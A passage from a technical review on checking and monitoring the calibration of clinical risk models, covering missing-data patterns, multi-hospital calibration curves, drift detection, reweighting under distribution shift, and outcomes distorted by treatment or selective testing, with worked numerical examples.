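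Ötles and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score alone and called it fair, but it was probably very poor. A model that gave every patient a 0.7% risk would have a Brier score of about 0.007, and this model's was 0.189, 27 times as high. Since more than 99% of patients had no infection, the Brier score is nearly the average squared score among uninfected patients, so their typical score must have been about 0.43, the square root of 0.189. One reason is that the team used each patient's highest daily score, which tends to be higher for longer stays. Such scores can still rank patients, and the planned use was to flag those above a cutoff, but they are not probabilities of infection. The rise in the Brier score from 0.163 to 0.186 mostly means that uninfected patients received higher scores in the second year. The study is therefore more useful for its design, which would work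 equally well with calibration curves, than for its calibration results.

It also shows how much live and archived records can differ. About 77% of the inputs differed between the two versions at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9. The scores differed by more than 0.5 in 46 admissions, 41 of which included many days when the live system had failed to run. The system failed on 10 of 356 days overall.

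To find out which differences mattered, the team replaced the live values with archived ones, one group of inputs at a time, using data from the first half of the trial. Replacing patients' medication histories produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live histories could differ from the archived ones because the live system had to combine archived and recent data to cover the previous 90 days. Replacing laboratory results made practically no difference, but this was one model at one hospital, and the same might not be true of a sepsis model that relies on lactate.

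The team fixed part of the problem by using the drugs nurses gave instead of the drugs doctors ordered. Orders appear earlier, but doctors often change them.

### Running a silent evaluation

A hospital that wants to know whether a fixed risk score is calibrated on its own live records can proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the model, the missing-data method and the moment of prediction.** The moment might be two hours after arrival. If the software draws random values to fill gaps, fix the number of draws too.
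2. **Log what the model receives.** Save the recorded values, the mask, the values that the software filled in, the score and the time. If possible, note why each value was missing: nobody ordered the test, the result was pending, or the data feed was down. Log failed runs too, because patients without a score may differ from the others.
3. **Hide the score from clinicians.** If they saw it, they might treat patients differently and change the outcomes.
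4. **Wait for the outcomes.** For death within 30 days, this means at least 30 days, plus time for the records to settle. At Michigan most corrections arrived within 30 days of discharge. The archive is the right place to look up outcomes, because late corrections make them more accurate.
5. **Draw a calibration curve from the logged scores.** Regress the outcomes on a smooth function of the log-odds of the predictions, and plot the result with a confidence band. If patients have several scores each, resample whole patients when calculating the band, since scores from one patient are not independent.
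6. **Repeat the analysis for each mask group and each site.** Define the groups by the logged mask, because the archived mask counts a result that was pending at the time as present.

The log in step 2 is hard to reconstruct because hospital databases overwrite old values. Ötles and colleagues argue that hospitals need a way to recover what the database contained at any past moment. A hospital that keeps the log can also later score the archived versions of the same records, which would show how much of any miscalibration comes from the data feed.

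### Too many masks and too few patients

The last step runs into a shortage of patients. Ten measurements that may be missing allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks. Suppose 200 patients share one of them and 5% of these patients die. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 1.5 percentage points,

so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 3 points, or 2% to 8%. (Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for low rates, gives 2.7% to 9.0%.)

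With an interval this wide, a model can pass the check despite a serious error. If the model gives all 200 patients a 5% risk, it predicts 10 deaths, and any count from 4 to 16 is compatible with that prediction. If the patients' true risk is 8%, the expected number of deaths is 16, so the model would pass more than half the time.

Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 point takes about 1,800 patients. Drawing a calibration curve with the 200 deaths that Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend takes 4,000 patients. Drawing one for each of the 1,024 masks would take over four million, even if every mask were equally common.

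Hospitals therefore have to combine masks. They can keep the common ones separate and pool the rest, which often works because, as Muller and colleagues found, a few masks usually cover most records. But the pooled records come from a mixture of unusual patients, so good average calibration across them is little evidence that the model is calibrated for any one mask. Grouping records by the number of missing values is simpler but usually worse. It can put a patient with no cholesterol result because the doctor thought them healthy in the same group as one with no blood gas result because the analyzer broke, and the model's errors for the two may cancel out.

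Clinical knowledge gives better groups. Laboratories often report several measurements from one sample, so those measurements go missing together and can count as one. If ten measurements come from four such panels, there are 16 possible masks instead of 1,024. Grouping by the logged reason a value is missing can be even more informative, since a pending test and a test that nobody ordered often carry different risks.

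Another option is to compare calibration between patients with and without each measurement, one measurement at a time. Ten measurements give 20 overlapping groups, and every patient belongs to ten of them. This would easily have exposed the failure at the invented Hospital B, where the model overestimated risk for tested patients and underestimated it for untested ones.

A regression can make these comparisons together:

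log-odds of P(Y = 1) = log-odds of p(X) + a + c₁M₁ + … + c₁₀M₁₀.

If the model is calibrated, a and all ten coefficients should be close to 0. The coefficient c_j measures how the model's error changes when measurement j is missing and the rest of the mask stays the same. At Hospital B, where only one test matters, a would be −1.11 and c would be 1.88, so the correction is −1.11 for tested patients and −1.11 + 1.88 = 0.77 for untested ones. The regression estimates 11 numbers instead of 1,024 separate rates, but it assumes that the errors from different missing measurements add up on the log-odds scale and are the same at every predicted risk. An analyst who doubts that the errors add up for two particular tests can add a term for patients who lack both.

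The hospital should choose its groups before looking at the outcomes. With 20 independent groups and a perfectly calibrated model, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval will miss the predicted rate.

### Deleting values on purpose

If few patients have a particular pattern of missing values, an analyst can create more records with that pattern by deleting values from fuller ones. The analyst then runs the model again and compares the new predictions with the known outcomes. Because the patients are the same before and after the deletion, any change in the predictions comes from the missing-data method.

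Deleting values at random imitates a broken analyzer or a lost file. Deleting them according to something in the record, such as blood pressure, imitates a testing rule that nurses follow. An analyst can also delete low cholesterol values more often than high ones, to imitate doctors who skip the test in healthy patients. The analyst then has to guess how much more often to delete the low values. No deletion can imitate a doctor who responds to a patient's pallor if nobody recorded the pallor.

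A model that works well in practice can therefore fail a deletion test. The model from the invented Hospital A uses only whether doctors tested lactate. If an analyst deletes the tests from the records, the model gives a 5.9% risk to the 260 tested patients, 29.2% of whom die. Yet 5.9% is exactly right for the patients doctors did not test. The result is still a valid warning about an outage. If no lactate results reached the record, the model would give all 1,000 patients a 5.9% risk, and 12% would die.

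A model can also pass a deletion test and still be miscalibrated on records with real gaps. Delord's intensive care model did not use lactate as an input, so deleting lactate would not change its predictions, but it overestimated mortality among patients without a lactate test. Deletion tests are most useful for preparing for technical failures and comparing imputation methods. Measuring calibration for patients whom doctors chose not to test requires those patients' outcomes.

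### Calibration curves for several hospitals

A single calibration curve for all sites can look good when one site's overestimates cancel another's underestimates. Fitting a separate curve for each site avoids this, but some curves may be based on very few patients.

In *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025) propose three ways to combine sites. They illustrate them with ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. Some hospitals had very few patients, so they merged the 17 into 14 groups of 38 to 360 patients. The share of malignant tumors ranged from 16% to 72% across groups. The pooled curve suggested that ADNEX underestimated risk overall.

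One of the three methods works in two stages. The analyst fits a smooth calibration curve in each hospital and reads off its height at a grid of predicted risks from 1% to 99%. At each point on the grid, a random-effects meta-analysis then combines the hospitals:

log-odds of the observed rate in hospital j = μ + ν_j + ε_j.

Here μ is the average over hospitals, ν_j is hospital j's true difference from that average, and ε_j is the sampling error in that hospital's curve. The standard deviation of ν_j is τ. Hospitals with more precise curves get more weight.

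The method gives two intervals around the average curve. The confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is. The prediction interval shows where the curve of a new hospital is likely to lie, so it also includes the real differences between hospitals. Suppose that at a predicted risk of 20%, the average observed rate across 14 hospitals is also 20%. Let τ be 0.5, and let each hospital's curve have a standard error of 0.4, both in log-odds. The standard error of the average is then

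√((0.5² + 0.4²) / 14) = 0.17,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 26%. The prediction interval uses √(0.5² + 0.17²) = 0.53 in place of 0.17 and runs from 8% to 41%.

With 140 hospitals, the confidence interval for the average would narrow to between 18% and 22%, but the prediction interval would still run from 9% to 40% because studying more hospitals does not reduce the differences between them. Even if a manufacturer truthfully reported excellent average calibration, a hospital about to install the model would still need to check calibration on its own patients. The prediction interval also assumes that the new hospital resembles the ones studied, so it is unreliable if doctors there order tests in a way that none of the others do.

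Of the other two methods, one divides each hospital's patients into groups by predicted risk and combines the matching groups across hospitals. This is simple, but the result depends on the number of groups, and the highest-risk tenth at a cancer center may have little in common with the highest-risk tenth at a general hospital. The other method fits a single regression to all the data and lets each hospital's curve deviate from the average. In simulations, this regression came closest to the true curves, while the two-stage method with splines (smoothly joined curve segments) gave the best prediction intervals. Barreñada and colleagues therefore recommend the two-stage method for the average curve and its prediction interval, and the regression for individual hospitals, especially small ones. They describe the work as an initial assessment. The two-stage intervals apply to one predicted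 risk at a time, so the chance that they contain a new hospital's whole curve is below 95%.

The same regression could help with rare masks if an analyst treated mask groups as though they were hospitals. Estimates for small groups would then draw on data from the other groups. But this could also pull an unusual group's curve toward the average when it should differ, as may be the case if doctors skipped a test for a particular reason.

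### Detecting calibration drift

A silent evaluation covers one period, and calibration can deteriorate afterward. In the dissertation *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis objects to updating models on a fixed schedule because different models deteriorate at different speeds and in different ways. Davis instead develops a system that updates the calibration curve as each outcome arrives and raises an alert when the model gets worse.

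The updating uses stochastic gradient descent, a method that makes a small correction after each observation. In its simplest form, the curve has an intercept a and a slope b, as in the check for weak calibration. Suppose a patient's predicted log-odds are z, the curve currently implies a risk q, and the outcome is y. The system then changes the curve to

a + η(y − q) and b + η(y − q)z,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.01 and q = 20%, a patient who has the outcome raises a by 0.008, and one who does not lowers it by 0.002. If 20% of such patients have the outcome, these changes cancel and the curve stays where it is. If the rate rises to 30%, a increases by an average of 0.001 per patient until the curve catches up. A larger η makes the system respond faster but also makes the curve jump around more.

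Each patient's calibration error is the gap between their predicted risk and the current curve. The detector keeps a window of recent errors and compares the older ones with the newer ones. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part of the window and sends an alert. The patients left in the window are candidates for updating the model, since they mostly arrived after the change. The detector accurately found calibration drift in simulations and case studies, and in the simulations its windows contained mainly patients from after the drift began.

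Davis also developed a test for choosing between recalibrating the model and refitting it, which favors the simpler update if it performs as well. These methods do not identify the cause of the drift. Swaminathan and colleagues use the term "reflexive recalibration" for updating a model automatically after every alert.

A window of fixed length is easier to run but slower to respond to change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models of 28-day survival for COVID-19 patients in New York City. The models' calibration worsened between the retrospective and prospective cohorts. The researchers checked calibration in the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward by 500 at a time, and updated the models whenever the error passed a threshold. The updated models always did better than the original ones. However, after a sudden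 change, only a quarter of the patients in the next window are new, so if mortality doubled from 10% to 20%, mortality across that window would be only 12.5%.

Hospitals usually monitor a model on all patients together, according to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which followed surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023. Pooled monitoring can miss drift in one mask group if another group drifts the opposite way, as happened at Hospital B.

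### AEGIS and alarms based on inputs

Calibration cannot be checked until outcomes are known, but changes in the inputs are visible immediately. AEGIS, a monitoring framework from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, uses both. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) designed it for medical AI that manufacturers retrain after release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers specify acceptable changes in advance, but its guidance does not define which measurements should trigger an update. The FDA's database of adverse events cannot be relied on to show when an update is needed, because a gradual loss of performance is not a reportable event.

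Each time new data arrive, AEGIS decides whether to approve a retrained model, approve it with extra monitoring, send it to clinicians for review, or reject it. It separately raises an alarm about the model already in use if that model's performance on the new data falls too far or if the inputs have changed drastically.

AEGIS calculates a drift score, which is the share of inputs whose distributions differ significantly between new patients and a reference group, after correcting for multiple tests. It compares each input using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. A score between 0.30 and 0.70 counts as minor drift, and one above 0.90 as major.

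Afdideh and colleagues tested the score on 34 inputs from a public sepsis dataset that covers two hospitals. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches from the reference hospital and 100 from the other. In the table, the AUROC is the chance that a batch from the other hospital gets a higher drift score than one from the reference hospital.

| Patients per batch | AUROC | Average drift score, other hospital | Batches from other hospital scoring above 0.30 |
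|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from the reference hospital passed 0.30, although with only 100 batches the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. The difference between the two hospitals is the same in every row, but the score rises from 0.039 to 0.538 because larger batches make small differences statistically significant. The score therefore depends partly on batch size. The paper takes the absence of scores above 0.90 to mean that the alarm is reserved for extreme changes, but batches much larger than 1,000 might pass that threshold without any greater change in the patients.

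The drift score is also of little use for checking calibration, because it covers only the distribution of the inputs. Afdideh and colleagues leave changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes to future work. The score would have missed the failure at Hospital B, which tested the same share of patients as Hospital A. In the sepsis demonstration, the software filled gaps with the median before running the drift tests, so a sudden rise in missing results would look like a cluster of values at the median. Monitoring the mask as well would make such a rise easy to recognize, but it would not help at Hospital B.

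The whole demonstration is a simulation on past data. Its inputs summarize each patient's entire stay in intensive care. One of the most influential is the length of stay, which no live model could know in advance. The team engineered several of the changes to check that each led to the intended decision. For the last one, they corrupted the labels and inputs of 25,000 training records. The retrained model's sensitivity fell to 0.428, below the minimum of 0.65, and AEGIS rejected it. Its AUROC was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first model. The model still ranked patients well, but its scores no longer suited the cutoff for alerts, so a monitor that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the failure. The thresholds the paper lists for the sepsis model cover sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and similar measures, so a hospital that relies on the predicted risks themselves would need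 to add one for calibration.

Small hospitals would also have to wait a long time for results. An intensive care unit that admits 50 patients a week would need ten weeks to collect a batch of 500, the size at which the drift score became reliable. It would need almost a year to collect that many from a mask group that makes up a fifth of its patients.

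## Estimating calibration when outcomes are late, altered by treatment or never recorded

The checks described so far compare predictions with what happened to the same patients, and a hospital often can't do that. It may have installed the model last week and have few outcomes yet. Doctors may have treated the patients with high scores and prevented some of the predicted events. Or the outcome may be known only for patients who had a particular test. An analyst then has to rely on other patients' outcomes and make assumptions about how the two groups compare.

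Even a short wait for outcomes can distort estimates of risk, because deaths are known at once but survival is known only at the end of the follow-up period. Suppose 20% of patients die within 30 days, and half of those deaths occur in the first ten days. A hospital has 100 patients admitted 30 days ago, of whom 20 have died, and 100 admitted ten days ago, of whom 10 have died. Of the 110 patients whose 30-day outcome is known, 30 (27%) died. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to estimate survival from incomplete follow-up, also uses the 90 recent patients who are still alive. In the first ten days after admission, 20 of all 200 patients died. Of the 90 patients from the earlier group who survived those ten days, 10 died in the next twenty. The estimated 30-day risk is 1 − (180/200) × (80/90) = 20%, which is correct as long as recent patients resemble earlier ones.

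### Reweighting source patients

If no outcomes have arrived, the analyst has only the new hospital's records and a source dataset with known outcomes. Under covariate shift, patients with the same record have the same risk in both places, so the source outcomes can stand in for the missing ones once the mix of patients is corrected. Each source patient gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how common that kind of record is in deployment divided by how common it is at the source:

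w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_source(x).

The outcome rate in deployment among patients with a given score is then

P_deployment(Y = 1 | score) = E_source[w(X) × Y | score] / E_source[w(X) | score].

This holds because the numerator is a sum over the records that receive that score. Each record contributes P_source(x) × w(x) × P(Y = 1 | x), up to a constant that also appears in the denominator. P_source(x) cancels, leaving P_deployment(x) × P(Y = 1 | x), as if the outcomes came from deployment patients. In practice, the analyst computes a weighted outcome rate for the source patients in each bin and compares it with the average prediction for the deployment patients in the same bin. The analyst has to apply the weights within each bin because ECE averages within bins before taking absolute values.

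The earlier cardiovascular model gave a 20% score to equal numbers of source patients with diabetes (true risk 25%) and without it (15%). At a clinic where 80% of the patients with that score have diabetes, source patients with diabetes get a relative weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and those without it get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the estimated rate is 23%.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that covariate shift leaves the outcome rate at each score unchanged exactly when patients with that score have the same average true risk in both populations. If the clinic had twice as many patients with a 20% score but still equal numbers of the two kinds, the model would be as well calibrated at that score in the clinic as at the source.

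Densities are hard to estimate for records with dozens of inputs, so analysts usually estimate the ratio directly. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, pool the source and deployment records and train a logistic regression to tell them apart. The weight is

w(x) = [P(deployment | x) / P(source | x)] × (number of source records / number of deployment records).

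With equal numbers of each, a record to which the classifier gives an 80% probability of coming from deployment gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The classifier needs to be calibrated too, because a probability of 90% would give a weight of 9. Wang and colleagues show that if no weight exceeds M, the average squared error in the weights is at most (M + 1)⁴ times the average squared error in the classifier's probabilities, or 625 times for M = 4. Their method, TransCal, is designed to limit large weights and then picks the temperature that minimizes the estimated calibration error.

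### The cost of unequal weights

Large weights also waste data. If a patient type makes up 10% of the source and 60% of deployment, its patients get a weight of 6 and everyone else gets 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size. For 1,000 source patients with known outcomes, it is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (100 × 6² + 900 × 0.44²) ≈ 265.

The estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 265 deployment patients, and its confidence interval is nearly twice as wide as it would be with 1,000. If the type made up only 1% of the source, the effective sample size would be 28, and if the source didn't include it at all, no weighting could represent it.

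Dong and colleagues object to weighting for this reason and instead train the network to satisfy their condition on calibration. In their tests on images of digits, a small network trained on two collections had an ECE of 61.9% on a third, very different one. The ECE was 63.7% with TransCal, 21.5% with their method, and 1.0% after recalibration with the true labels of the new images. The assumption behind covariate shift is safer for digits than for medical data, because a picture of a 7 shows a 7 in any collection, but the risk associated with a set of test results can change.

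### Label shift and LaSCal

Under label shift, the density ratio depends on the outcome, so weights based on inputs alone give the wrong answer. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, derive an estimator for this case. Let ω be the outcome rate in deployment divided by the rate at the source. Then

P_deployment(Y = 1 | score) = ω × P_source(score and Y = 1) / P_deployment(score).

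The numerator comes from source patients who had the outcome. Label shift changes how many such patients there are, but not how their scores are distributed. The denominator is the share of deployment patients with that score, which the hospital can calculate without knowing any outcomes.

Suppose a diagnostic model gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%. It is calibrated on a source dataset of 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease: 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it get the high score. In deployment, 320 of 1,000 patients get the high score. If π is the new disease rate,

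0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.32,

so π is 20% and ω is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At the source, 400 of the 1,000 patients had both the disease and a high score. The estimated disease rate among high-score patients in deployment is 0.4 × 0.40 / 0.32 = 50%, far below the 80% that the model predicts. The prevalence-odds correction gives the same answer here, but it needs calibrated source scores and the LaSCal estimator does not.

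The team tested the estimator on images of lymph node tissue, some of which contained tumor. The ratio of negative to positive images was 5:1 in the source data, and the researchers varied it from 5:1 to 1:4 in the deployment data. The estimates followed the true calibration error throughout, though they became more variable as the shift grew. Accurate estimates required about 4,000 images. With 1,000, the estimator tended to overestimate the error, which is safer than underestimating it. The estimator is also unreliable when one class is rare, because ω is then hard to estimate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a newer way to estimate the weights under the same assumption.

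The researchers created these shifts by sampling the classes in different proportions, so the assumption held by design. Popordanoska and colleagues also used the estimator to recalibrate text models on product reviews. This reduced the average calibration error from 19.2 to 3.4 on the paper's scale. TransCal, which assumes covariate shift, reduced it to 10.3. The two methods did equally well on wildlife photographs.

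### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a change in risk

The 320 high scores in the example could also result from covariate shift alone, or from covariate shift combined with a new treatment that halves everyone's risk.

| | Source | Deployment, covariate shift | Deployment, label shift | Deployment, covariate shift and halved risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases among patients with an 80% score | 400 of 500 | 256 of 320 | 160 of 320 | 128 of 320 |
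| Cases among patients with a 20% score | 100 of 500 | 136 of 680 | 40 of 680 | 68 of 680 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The deployment records are identical in all three scenarios, so any method that uses only those records and the source data must give the same estimate in each, although the true ECE ranges from 0 to 0.20. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the corresponding result for accuracy. An analyst can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the source data and the new inputs, leave just one possible relationship between inputs and outcomes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a similar result for prediction sets.

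Conversely, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns against concluding that the relationship has changed just because one attempt at weighting failed. The weights may have been poor, or the source may have lacked some kinds of patient.

Observing a few outcomes helps more than improving the estimator. If the hospital reviewed the charts of 50 randomly chosen high-score patients, it would expect to find about 40 cases under covariate shift, 25 under label shift and 20 if a treatment had also halved the risk. This sample is large enough to rule out pure covariate shift, but not to distinguish between the other two explanations.

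### What adding the mask to the weights fixes

The analyst can treat the mask as part of the record when computing the weights. Suppose, as before, that half of the source patients with a 20% score have a lactate result and a 30% risk, and the other half have no result and a 10% risk. If 80% of the patients with that score at a new hospital lack a result, the weights are 0.4 for source patients with a result and 1.6 for those without. The estimated rate at the new hospital is 14%, so the model overestimates risk there, which the analyst could miss if the weights were computed without the mask.

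The calculation assumes that a missing result means the same thing in both places. That holds under the conditions Zhou and colleagues give for missingness shift to reduce to covariate shift, but it fails if doctors order tests for reasons they don't record. At the invented Hospitals A and B, which tested the same share of patients, every weight would equal 1 and the estimated ECE at B would be 0, although the true ECE was 9 percentage points.

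Overlap can also fail if nurses order lactate tests for patients with a systolic pressure below 100 at the source hospital but below 90 at the new one. The source then has no untested patients with pressures between 90 and 100, while the new hospital does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the structure of missing data might help in such cases. In this example, the analyst can delete the lactate results of source patients in that range. Both testing rules depend only on recorded pressure, so these patients have the same outcome rate as the new hospital's untested patients with the same values.

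### Weighting with published summary statistics

A developer may not have records from the hospitals that will use a model. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, tried to compensate for this using only averages and standard deviations from a published meta-analysis. Their data covered 3,245 patients who had surgery at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They ran separate analyses for patients who had surgery alone and those who also had chemotherapy, and each analysis included five hospitals.

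The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between each patient's predicted risk and the observed rate at that risk. A model of five-year recurrence built on patients treated with surgery alone at Johns Hopkins had an ICI below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Five-year recurrence-free survival was 22% at Johns Hopkins and 62% in Graz, so most of that error probably reflects the difference in average risk. Validating the model only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have missed this problem and suggested that it transferred well.

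To compute the weights, the team sorted training patients into eight groups by predicted risk. They simulated a wider population from the meta-analysis's mean and standard deviation for recurrence, then weighted each group by its share of the simulated population divided by its share of the training data. The weighted models had a lower ICI than unweighted ones when tested on all the other hospitals' patients combined (p = 0.037). When results were averaged across separate hospitals, at least one version of the weighting helped for three of the five surgery-alone training cohorts, and weighting by predicted risk alone helped for four of the five chemotherapy cohorts. The improvements ranged from about 5% to more than 50%, and discrimination hardly changed. A version that also weighted by patients' characteristics tended to do worse, probably because the published studies reported those characteristics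 inconsistently.

The evidence is modest, partly because the comparisons reuse the same hospitals' patients and so are not independent. It is also unclear why the weights work. A patient's group depends only on the patient's characteristics, so the weights change the mix of training patients but not the recurrence rate for each kind of patient. They therefore don't correct for differences in risk between patients with the same characteristics, although Bertsimas and colleagues present them that way. Any gain must arise because the models are too simple or too heavily smoothed to be right for every kind of patient.

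The study assessed clinical usefulness for a different proposal, in which a hospital chooses the published model whose development cohort had recurrence-free survival closest to that of its own patients. The measure was net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects needlessly. For Johns Hopkins patients, the models from Yokohama and Rotterdam had a higher net benefit than either treating everyone or treating no one over a range of risk thresholds, while the models from Cleveland and Graz offered little or no advantage. A model from a similar cohort was not always useful. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, but nearly all its predictions there lay between 20% and 45%, and using it was hardly better than treating everyone. A hospital also needs its own survival figures to choose a model this way, and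 with those it could instead adjust an existing model's intercept.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Outcomes can also be complete and still misleading, because treatment prompted by a correct warning can make a model look as if it overpredicts.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 40% without extra treatment, and the prediction is right on average. Half of them look ill and have a 60% risk, and half look well and have a 20% risk. Doctors treat 80% of the patients who look ill and 20% of those who look well, and treatment halves the risk.

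| | Treated | Events among treated | Untreated | Events among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 400 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Look well | 100 | 10 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 500 | 130 | 500 | 140 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 270 have the event, or 27%. Dropping the treated patients raises the rate only to 28%, because most of the untreated patients looked well. To estimate the risk without treatment, the analyst weights each untreated patient by 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient goes untreated. The 100 untreated patients who looked ill each get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so they represent 500 patients with 300 events. The 400 who looked well each get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so they represent 500 patients with 100 events. The weighted rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, which matches the prediction.

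In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) extend this approach to treatments that can start at any time. To check predictions for patients who never start treatment, they follow each patient until treatment begins and count the rest of the follow-up as missing. Similar patients who remain untreated get more weight from then on. A weighted Kaplan–Meier estimate for each group of patients with similar predicted risks gives one point on the calibration curve.

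The method needs several assumptions besides a correct model of who gets treated. The data must include everything that influences both treatment and the outcome, whether or not the prediction model uses it. In the example, if nobody recorded who looked ill, every untreated patient would get a weight of 2 and the estimate would stay at 28%. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. If doctors treated everyone who looked ill, no untreated patient could represent them. Finally, the outcome recorded for an untreated patient must be the one the no-treatment strategy would have produced, which requires a clear definition of what counts as treatment.

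In simulations with a correct model, the method showed good calibration, while comparing predictions with untreated patients alone wrongly suggested miscalibration. When the researchers broke the method's assumptions, it became biased, but less so than the simpler comparison in 58 of 64 cases. They then applied it to 43,190 people on the American liver transplant waiting list, using 70% of the data to develop models and the rest to test them. The average predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The ratios of observed to expected events were 0.98 and 1.06 respectively. Both models underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, so the ratios were again close to 1 even though the predictions were too spread out. No patient can be observed both with and without a transplant, so these results still depend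 on the registry recording the reasons for giving someone an organ.

### Monitoring a model that changes care

Weights are harder to use in continuous monitoring because doctors' trust in a model changes with experience, and so does the probability of treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, identify two conditions under which a hospital can use unweighted data from untreated patients to detect a change in calibration.

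One condition is that, among patients with the same score, whether they are treated is unrelated to what would happen to them without treatment. The untreated patients at each score then have the same underlying risk as everyone else with that score. The analyst can relax this condition by comparing patients who also share other recorded factors that influence treatment. The other condition allows doctors to act on unrecorded signs, provided that the resulting bias stays constant over time. In the example, the untreated rate was 28% and the true risk 40%, a gap of 12 points. If the gap stays at 12 and the untreated rate rises to 33%, the true risk has risen to 45%. But if doctors begin treating 90% of patients who look ill, the untreated rate falls to 24% and the gap widens to 16 points, although nobody's underlying risk has changed.

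Their method adds up the differences between observed and expected outcomes as patients arrive, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit that accounts for chance. In simulations, heavy reliance on the model delayed alarms if the change in risk was concentrated among high-risk patients, because doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and few of the patients who would have revealed the change remained untreated. If the constant-bias condition failed when risks changed, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%. When the researchers applied the method to a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery, it raised an alarm for the original model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

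Feng and colleagues mention the option of randomly withholding recommendations from some patients where that is ethical. This removes the model's influence on those patients' care, but doctors still treat them as they see fit, so the outcomes show risk under usual care, not risk without treatment. A later paper, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), argues that a hospital should first define its monitoring target in causal terms, because the target determines whether ordinary records are enough or an experiment is necessary.

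### Outcomes known only for tested patients

Some outcomes are recorded only if a doctor orders a test. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a predicted 19% risk of a raised troponin level, a sign of heart damage. The 300 with chest pain have a true risk of 40% and the 700 without it have a true risk of 10%, so the prediction is right on average. Doctors test 90% of the patients with chest pain and 20% of the others.

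Of the 410 tested patients, 122 (30%) have a raised level, so the model seems to underpredict. If the database records untested patients as negative, the rate is 12% and the model seems to overpredict. Weighting each tested patient by 1 divided by the probability of testing gives 108/0.9 + 14/0.2 = 190 cases, or 19%. The analyst also has to decide which patients to assess calibration for. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the rate in the whole population from the rate among people without a measured outcome, which is 11.5% here.

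Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this correction with the density ratio, for a hospital that has no outcomes of its own. Each tested source patient gets the weight

w(x) × 1 / P(tested | x).

If half of the new hospital's patients with a 19% score have chest pain, the density ratios are 0.5/0.3 and 0.5/0.7, and the estimated rate there is 25%. The calculation relies on the assumptions of both corrections: patients with the same record have the same risk whether or not doctors test them, that risk is the same at both hospitals, every kind of patient has some chance of being tested, and the source includes every kind of patient seen in deployment. The data cannot confirm the first two. Delord's intensive care study suggests that the first often fails, since untested patients in that study died less often than their records predicted.

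The full method also fits a model of the expected prediction error and uses the weights only to correct that model's mistakes, which makes the estimate less sensitive to poor weights. Ulichney and Coston evaluated it on patients from four American hospitals in the eICU database, with simulated outcomes and testing. It had the smallest bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from the source. Correcting for only the patient mix or only the selective testing gave misleading results. In further simulations, every method became biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and the outcome, or when the risk relationship changed. Ulichney and Coston also estimated errors for four real laboratory outcomes, including troponin, but had no true values to compare them with.

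These experiments report the mean absolute error, which does not measure calibration and can be lower for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. If every patient's true risk is 20%, predicting 20% gives an average absolute error of 0.32, and predicting 0% gives 0.20. Evaluators can instead use the same weights to estimate the observed rate in each score bin, as in the troponin example. If unrecorded reasons affect which patients doctors test, measuring troponin in a random sample of the untested patients, perhaps from leftover blood, is more reliable than weighting.

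## Prediction sets for patients with missing measurements

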